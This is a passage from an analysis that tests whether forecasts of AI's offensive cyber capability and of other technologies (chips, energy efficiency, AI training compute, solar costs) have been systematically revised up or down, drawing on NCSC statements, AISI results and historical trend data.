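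Nationally significant incidents fell by 61% in a year when AI's hacking ability was growing quickly. The fall may have nothing to do with AI, and it could reflect a change in how the NCSC classifies incidents. But anyone who counts the earlier rise in the forecast's favour should also count the fall against it. The forecast was about AI's contribution, and these totals don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

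The May 2025 judgement about vulnerability research has partly come true. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Horne as saying that major technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But these are flaws that defenders found and fixed, whereas the NCSC had forecast that AI would give attackers access to systems. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

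Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining hacking software designed for authorised security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. These findings match its May 2025 forecasts that AI would help attackers exploit known flaws and that more groups would gain access to AI tools.

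These forecasts came true before their 2027 deadline, but they may not have come true earlier than the NCSC expected, because "by 2027" includes every earlier date and the NCSC gave no most likely year.

The NCSC thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. That judgement looks much less safe than it did. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Two OpenAI models later completed AISI's Zero Energy range. Most of the summer break-ins were not advanced, and nobody was defending the range. None of these cases was an attack by a criminal or a state, so the NCSC's judgement hasn't failed yet.

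In May 2025, the NCSC judged that there was only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and that judgement also looks right so far. The UK government has since allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents, but universal access is still a long way off.

None of the NCSC's main judgements has clearly failed, but this is weak evidence about bias because most of them were easy to satisfy. Even if events described as "highly likely" always happened, showing that the phrase is too cautious would take 29 independent successes in a row. At a stated probability of 90%, any shorter run would have more than a 5% chance of occurring. Showing that the phrase is too alarmist would take at least five failures out of ten.

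### The Five Eyes statement

In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They predicted that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The rest of the document is a "call to action" addressed to leaders of organisations, and such advice can't turn out true or false as a forecast can.

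The forecast gives a rough deadline but doesn't clearly define what will happen by then. In September, Martin wrote that the nature of the "fundamental transformation" was still unclear. Software companies had released fixes at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks. If the agencies meant that AI would change how quickly people find flaws, they were right within three months. If they meant a wave of attacks, the first official sign of one came in November, and the NCSC gave no figure for its size.

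If the timeline is months, a risk assessment that an organisation reviews once a year can be out of date for much of the year. The NCSC's last two assessments were about 18 months apart, and time horizons that double every 4.7 months grow about 14-fold in that time.

This growth doesn't by itself justify an upward revision, because the NCSC's forecasts for 2027 should already have included the improvement it expected.

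### The NCSC's call to reassess risk

On 1 December 2026, after AISI announced the Zero Energy results, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC considered the results "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk. It also wanted them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

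The step up is a judgement about what AI can already do, and the rest is advice. Neither revises the forecasts for 2028. The advice to patch within hours suggests that the NCSC expects attackers to exploit flaws faster than it did in May 2025, when it put the time from disclosure to exploitation at days. But the NCSC could also have shortened the deadline because patching late had become more harmful, so the advice doesn't amount to a new estimate of that time.

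The NCSC had also warned in May 2025 that "technical surprise is likely", which means a probability of 55% to 75% on its scale. If it expected AI mostly to surprise by being more capable than forecast, and had some idea by how much, it should have raised its other judgements immediately. But its forecasts could still have been unbiased if it meant only that it couldn't tell what form the surprise would take.

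### Moving end dates

Each assessment has a later end date than the one before, which can move an event from "realistic possibility" to "likely" even when the analysts haven't changed their minds. Suppose an attack has a 25% chance of happening in any year. It then has a 44% chance of happening within two years, which is a "realistic possibility", and a 58% chance within three, which is "likely". An agency that extended its forecast from two years to three would appear to have revised it upward.

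The opposite can happen if the agency always looks two years ahead. Its forecast would stay at 44%, although each year without an attack should lower the probability of an attack by the original deadline. To test for revisions, the NCSC would have to publish updated probabilities for its 2027 judgements before publishing new judgements for 2028.

### Does a duty to warn make forecasts too high?

The NCSC both forecasts threats and advises organisations. People will blame it more for failing to warn of a serious attack than for warning of one that never happens, so it has a reason to overestimate threats.

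A duty to warn justifies advice at low probabilities, but it doesn't justify overstating them. If an unnecessary warning costs $C_f$ and a missed attack costs $C_m$, an agency should warn when the probability of an attack is above

$$\frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If missing an attack is nine times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 10%. The agency can give an honest forecast of 20%, which is "highly unlikely" on its scale, and still tell everyone to prepare. The NCSC separates its forecasts from its advice to some extent. In May 2025, it saw only a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, but still regarded keeping pace with frontier AI as critical.

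If the duty to warn did lead an agency to state probabilities that were too high, its revisions would tend to go down, as with any forecaster who prefers false alarms to missed dangers. Upward revisions from such an agency would be stronger evidence that it was surprised than the same revisions from a neutral forecaster. This would not hold if the agency used stronger words each year because people had ignored its last warning.

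The NCSC's recent statements seem more balanced than alarmist. Horne warned in November of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but noted that AI had not created new ways to attack. In its annual review, the NCSC predicts that defenders will keep a "structural advantage" if they invest in it. David Chismon, an NCSC chief technology officer, was gloomier in September, arguing that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders and that AI-enabled attacks would therefore likely grow. The NCSC later dated the start of the rise to that month, so Chismon may have been describing a change that had already begun.

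### Secret evidence and unused capability

Testing for biased revisions means checking whether a forecaster ignored information she already had. Outsiders can't check this for the NCSC, because its assessments draw on classified intelligence. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the May 2025 assessment, called it a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor. A new public judgement could reflect recent progress, a new secret source, or a decision to release something the analysts had believed for a year. The NCSC may also know of attacks it can't disclose that would show whether some of its forecasts were right.

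A model's test score is also a poor guide to how soon attackers will use it, because attackers who can get in with a stolen password have little reason to pay for a better model. Constantin reported that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials and social engineering, and that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways.

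A delay before attackers use a new capability can make a threat forecast too high even when the capability forecast behind it was too low. If AI learns to find software flaws two years sooner than expected but criminals take three years longer to adopt it, the attacks will come a year later than forecast. The NCSC's threat judgements therefore can't show whether forecasts of AI's hacking ability are biased, although they may be more useful than capability forecasts to someone deciding how much to spend on defence.

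## Doubling estimates for chips and computing power

Engineers have published growth rates for computer hardware since the 1960s, and several of these rates have been revised more times than any estimate of AI's hacking ability. The best-known revision was towards slower growth, although most revisions should have been upward if people who measure fast-growing technology tended to underestimate it.

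### Moore's law and its first revision

Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each component until so many chips come out faulty that the cost rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, put the lowest-cost number at 50 components per chip. He observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He thought the rate might even increase in the short term.

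Moore had five data points, according to Mollick's (2006) history of Moore's law. Microprocessor Report (2004) noted that 50 components doubling every year would become 51,200 by 1975, not the 65,000 Moore predicted. His number makes more sense if the count starts with a single transistor in 1959, because 16 doublings turn 1 into 65,536.

The forecast was about right, if anything slightly high. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counted nine doublings in the ten years instead of the predicted ten, which would put the result at about half the forecast level.

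In a speech ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area. Finer lines had let engineers pack components 32 times more densely. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, mainly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface:

$$20 \times 32 \times 100 = 64{,}000 \approx 2^{16}$$

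Moore saw no reason for the growth in area or the shrinking of lines to slow soon. But the newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, so he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Without cleverness, growth would have been 640-fold in 16 years, or one doubling every 21 months. He suggested that the pace might slow to about one doubling every two years by 1980.

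The Los Angeles Times put the average doubling time from 1975 to 2005 at 21 months. The exact match with Moore's breakdown is partly luck, since the two remaining factors might not have kept their old pace for thirty years. Still, Moore had identified a source of growth that was about to run out and lowered his forecast before the slowdown appeared in the data. Someone who only fitted a line to the component counts would have kept predicting yearly doubling.

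Even the lower forecast was too high at first. Moore had assumed that charge-coupled devices, a dense new type of memory, would reach the market and keep growth fast for a few more years. He recalled in a conversation printed by Microprocessor Report (2005) that they failed because slight radioactivity in the packaging corrupted the stored data. According to Mollick, the slowdown therefore came almost immediately, and chips in the late 1970s had fewer components than Moore had predicted.

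Moore remembered it differently, saying in Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended* that growth had slowed less quickly than he expected and that the count had doubled every 18 months for a while. The two accounts may describe different years, and they use different measures. Mollick calculated a doubling time of 26 months for the number of transistors per square millimetre of memory chip. Chips were also getting larger, and if their area had kept growing as it did between 1959 and 1975, transistors per chip would have doubled every 16 months.

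Moore's charts also show how the choice of data can hide a period of slow growth. His 1975 chart omits chips introduced between 1965 and 1968. He later explained that no product from those years had come close to the limit of what manufacturers could make. Mollick notes that including them would have put several points below the trend line. AISI also plots only the most capable models of each period, but it selects them by comparing them with other models, which is safer than comparing them with the expected trend.

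### Eighteen months and twenty-four

Many people know Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months. Moore attributed that figure to Dave House, a colleague at Intel, and said it described computing power, according to an interview in Engineer Live. Computing power can grow faster than the number of transistors because each transistor also gets faster. If the number of transistors doubles every 24 months, their speed has to improve by only 12% a year for computing power to double every 18 months. The two figures measure different things, so both can be right and neither is a revision of the other.

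According to Microprocessor Report, people instead arrived at 18 months by taking the midpoint of Moore's 12 and 24 months when chip progress sped up again. Those who applied the 18-month figure to transistor counts did revise their growth estimates upward, but by too much.

Starting from 50 components in 1965, the magazine used all three versions to project the count for 2004. Doubling every 12 months gave 27.4 trillion components, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 24 months 37 million. Intel's processors that year had between 125 million and 592 million transistors, or a doubling every 20 to 22 months since 1965. That is between the popular 18-month and 24-month versions, although faster doubling in the first decade shortens the average.

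Measures of AI hardware growth can be confused in the same way. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, a doubling time of 8.7 months, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, a doubling time of 5.5 months. If a newspaper reported the first figure one year and the second the next, growth would appear to have accelerated even though the figures measure different things.

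### The semiconductor roadmaps

The chip industry's roadmaps allow a better test because successive editions gave dates for the same targets. The US Semiconductor Industry Association published national roadmaps in the 1990s, and an international group took over at the end of the decade. Experts from chip makers and their suppliers agreed on the year each generation of chips would go into production. They measured a generation by its half-pitch, half the distance between neighbouring lines on a memory chip.

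| Roadmap edition | 130 nanometres | 100 nanometres | 70 nanometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 1997 | 2003 | 2006 | 2009 |
| 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2008 |
| 2001 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 |

Each new edition moved all of these dates one or two years earlier. The nine upward revisions are not independent, because a factory that reaches 130 nanometres early can also start on 100 nanometres early. If each edition is counted once, all three revisions were upward, which has a one-in-eight chance if upward and downward revisions are equally likely.

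The reason for the revisions is better evidence of bias than their number. In 1994 the experts assumed that each generation would take about three years, but the industry then took two, reaching 250 nanometres in 1997, 180 in 1999 and 130 in 2001. Each new edition updated the starting point but still assumed steps of about three years after it. The 1999 edition, for example, had 180 nanometres in 1999, 130 in 2002 and 100 in 2005. By 2001, two short steps in a row had given the experts a reason to shorten the assumed interval as well.

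But the 2003 edition kept the dates set in 2001 for the next generations, 90 nanometres in 2004 and 65 in 2007, instead of moving them earlier again. The first clear delays came towards the end of the decade, when the experts postponed their targets for the length of a transistor's gate, another measure of its size, by several years.

Intel's schedule suggests that the fast pace lasted longer. Microprocessor Report listed the company's goal of a new manufacturing process every two years, with 90 nanometres in 2003, 65 in 2005 and 45 in 2007. Judged against these dates, the roadmap was still too slow. However, process names no longer corresponded to half-pitch, so the two schedules are not forecasts of the same thing.

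A roadmap can also change the pace it predicts. Mollick describes Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy because firms built their production schedules around it. A company that expects its rivals to meet the roadmap has a reason to finish a year earlier, and if several do, the next edition has to bring the dates forward. AI developers compete just as hard, but they have no similar reason to use AISI's doubling time as a production target.

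### Energy efficiency

The engineer Jonathan Koomey and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the number of computations per unit of energy had doubled every 1.57 years since the 1940s. Koomey later found that the doubling time since 2000 had been about 2.6 years. Over a decade, the first rate gives an 83-fold improvement and the second a 14-fold one.

Until the early 2000s, making transistors smaller also let engineers lower the voltage, so each operation needed less energy. Lowering the voltage further then became difficult because small transistors leak current even when switched off.

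The slowdown had therefore begun about ten years before the 2011 estimate, but fitting one trend to six decades of data obscured it. AISI's eight-month estimate obscured a speedup in the same way. A long fitting period delays the recognition of any change in pace, so growth estimates are later revised upward if growth has sped up and downward if it has slowed.

### Computing power used to train AI

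OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Sevilla and colleagues collected a larger set of models for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. This lowers the estimated growth rate from 11.5-fold a year to about fourfold.

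OpenAI's estimate depended heavily on the last model in its chart, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which used an exceptional amount of computing power for its time. A doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied the computing power used in the largest training runs by more than 500 between AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017 and the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020, but by OpenAI's figures, GPT-3 used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

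When a fitted line ends with an outlier, later results are likely to bring it back towards the ordinary trend. Analysts now face this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, which was far above the earlier hacking trend in April 2026. A line fitted to results up to that month would be steeper than one that also includes the modest gains of the next few months. Adding those months would therefore lower the estimated growth rate, even if AI were improving faster than in 2025.

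Epoch AI's estimate of hardware growth has also fallen. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months, after a faster surge in 2023.

### Anthropic's correction

Most developers keep secret how much computing they used to train a model, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that were the most capable available at the time. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes the company as adding that many used "considerably less".

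An earlier correction concerned Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic told a writer, whose note Willison (2025) reproduced, that it was not a $10^{26}$ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Both corrections lowered the outside estimates.

Lower levels don't necessarily mean slower growth, since a uniform overestimate leaves the doubling time unchanged. But if outsiders had been right about the models of three years ago and overestimated only the latest ones, the doubling time would be much longer. A six-month doubling time gives six doublings in three years. A fourfold overestimate at the end accounts for two of them, and the remaining four give a doubling time of nine months. Anthropic published only an upper limit for most models, which isn't enough to tell whether outsiders overestimated all the models by the same factor or only the latest ones.

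Operations can be performed at different numerical precisions, so a lower count does not always mean a smaller training run. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov lowered an earlier guess of $3 \times 10^{26}$ 8-bit operations for the Opus 4 models. Nesov now thinks that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, which older chips process at half the speed, and about half as much hardware. Together these changes cut the estimate by a factor of four, but only the factor of two from hardware represents a smaller training run.

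Nesov's forecast for a model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 fell from $6 \times 10^{27}$ 8-bit operations to $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ 16-bit operations. The two would take nearly the same time on Nvidia's Rubin chips, which process 8-bit numbers 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit numbers, so the fourfold drop may barely count as a downward revision.

The same correction suggests higher forecasts for hacking ability. If Anthropic needed less computing power than outsiders thought to reach a given level of capability, then better training methods must have contributed more, and forecasts of how many companies could afford to build a model as capable as Claude would have to rise. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects capabilities may grow faster as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even without much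 larger training runs. Since June, Anthropic has also proposed that rules for large developers start at $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold it previously supported.

### Trend forecasts for many technologies

Moore's law is famous because it held for so long, so it is a poor sample of technological forecasts. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used a wider sample, the historical costs of 53 technologies. For each year in the data, they estimated the rate of decline from the few years before it, extended it forward by up to 20 years and compared the forecast with the actual cost.

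Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock. The simplest version shows why such forecasts quickly become uncertain. Let $K$ be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, $m$ the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and $\tau$ the number of years forecast. The variance of the error is

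$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up over $\tau$ years. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which recurs in every year of the forecast. With five years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the terms are 10 and 20, so two-thirds of the variance comes from error in the estimated drift. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next.

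After Farmer and Lafond rescaled the errors, those for different technologies and forecast lengths roughly followed the single distribution that the model predicts, which is centred on zero. Forecasts that extended a measured trend were therefore often inaccurate, but they had no strong general tendency to underestimate progress. The sample somewhat favours trend forecasts because it excludes technologies whose costs had shown no clear improvement.

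### Solar power

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasts that were repeatedly too low. Rupert Way and colleagues, in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a 23% drop and the most optimistic at most 46%, while the actual rate implies 80%.

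The projections came from a small number of energy models with similar assumptions, so they amount to far fewer than 2,905 independent mistakes. But the modellers had the information to make a better forecast. Farmer and Lafond put the long-run fall in the price of solar modules at about 10% a year. Extending that rate for a decade gives a 65% drop, which is still smaller than the actual drop but much closer to it than the projections were. The energy modellers had assumed that a decades-old trend was about to slow sharply, and they kept assuming this even after the slowdown failed to happen.

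The International Energy Agency's yearly outlooks had a similar record on solar power. For years, their main scenarios showed annual installations staying roughly level, and each new edition had to start from a higher number. The agency could reply that these were scenarios based on existing policies, not forecasts, much as AISI says that its fitted curve is not a prediction. People still used both sets of numbers for planning.

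The solar modellers went wrong by predicting less growth than the trend implied. AISI's estimates follow the trend, so they do not have this fault. The modellers were more like the experts who expected METR's time horizons to grow much more slowly in 2026 than they had since 2023.

### Which way the revisions went

| Quantity | First estimate | Later estimate or result | Direction | Main reason |
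|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | doubling every 12 months (1965) | every 24 months (1975) | slower | little wasted space left on chips |
| Computing performance | doubling every 18 months | – | no revision | a different quantity from components |
| Start of 130-nanometre production | 2004 (1994 edition) | 2001 (2001 edition) | faster | generations took two years instead of three |
| Computations per unit of energy | doubling every 1.57 years (2011) | every 2.6 years since 2000 | slower | engineers could no longer cut voltage as before |
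| Computing for the largest AI training runs | doubling every 3.4 months (2018) | every 6 months (2022) | slower | more models, less weight on one outlier |
| Computing used to train Claude models | outside estimates, often above $10^{26}$ operations | mostly below $10^{26}$ (2026) | lower level, growth unclear | disclosure by the developer |
| Cost of solar power | falling 2.6% a year (average projection) | fell 15% a year | faster | modellers expected the trend to slow |

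In the five rows with a clear change in pace, three estimates were revised towards slower growth and two towards faster growth. These cases are too few, and too famous, to give a reliable base rate, but they do show that estimates of fast technological growth don't always move up.

### How much of this applies to hacking ability?

The downward revisions for chips had physical causes, because designers had no wasted space left to remove and engineers could not lower the voltage any further. Nobody has identified a similar limit that AI hacking ability is about to reach, so the chip record is a weak reason to expect AISI's next estimate of the doubling time to be longer.

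Hacking ability also has no physical unit. Anyone can recount the components on a chip from 1975, but a model's estimated time horizon can change when it is measured with a new task suite.

Hacking ability has no unit, and quantities that do have one predict it only loosely. Kaplan compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further on problems and instructions. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. The difference came from the later stage of training, when models learn to write code and solve problems.

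The link is also weak in the other direction. Radar Digital also reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has improved four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of capability showed no comparable acceleration. Earlier, capability sped up without a matching change in chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its general index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when growth in AI chip sales was settling down after its 2023 surge.

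Moore's method may be more useful for forecasting AI hacking ability than his numbers are. He split growth into its sources and asked which of them could continue. An analyst could try the same for hacking ability by separately estimating growth in computing power, training methods and the number of tokens a model may use per task. If one source had grown unusually fast and was close to a limit, such as the money companies can spend on computing, the analyst should predict slower growth before the measured trend slows. If AI was speeding up the search for better training methods, the analyst should predict faster growth before the trend shows it. This would be harder than it was for Moore because capability scores, unlike his component counts, are not a simple product of the factors behind them.

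Farmer and Lafond's formula can at least show how uncertain a short trend is. AISI based its 4.7-month doubling time on about 15 months of results. If monthly progress in hacking ability also follows a random walk with drift, the variance of a forecast 24 months ahead has two parts, measured in units of one month's shock variance. Future shocks contribute 24, and error in the estimated pace contributes $24^2/15$, or about 38. The typical error is therefore 1.6 times as large as if AISI knew the true pace. With five years of data at the same pace, it would be only 1.2 times as large, but averaging over five years would also have hidden much of the recent acceleration.
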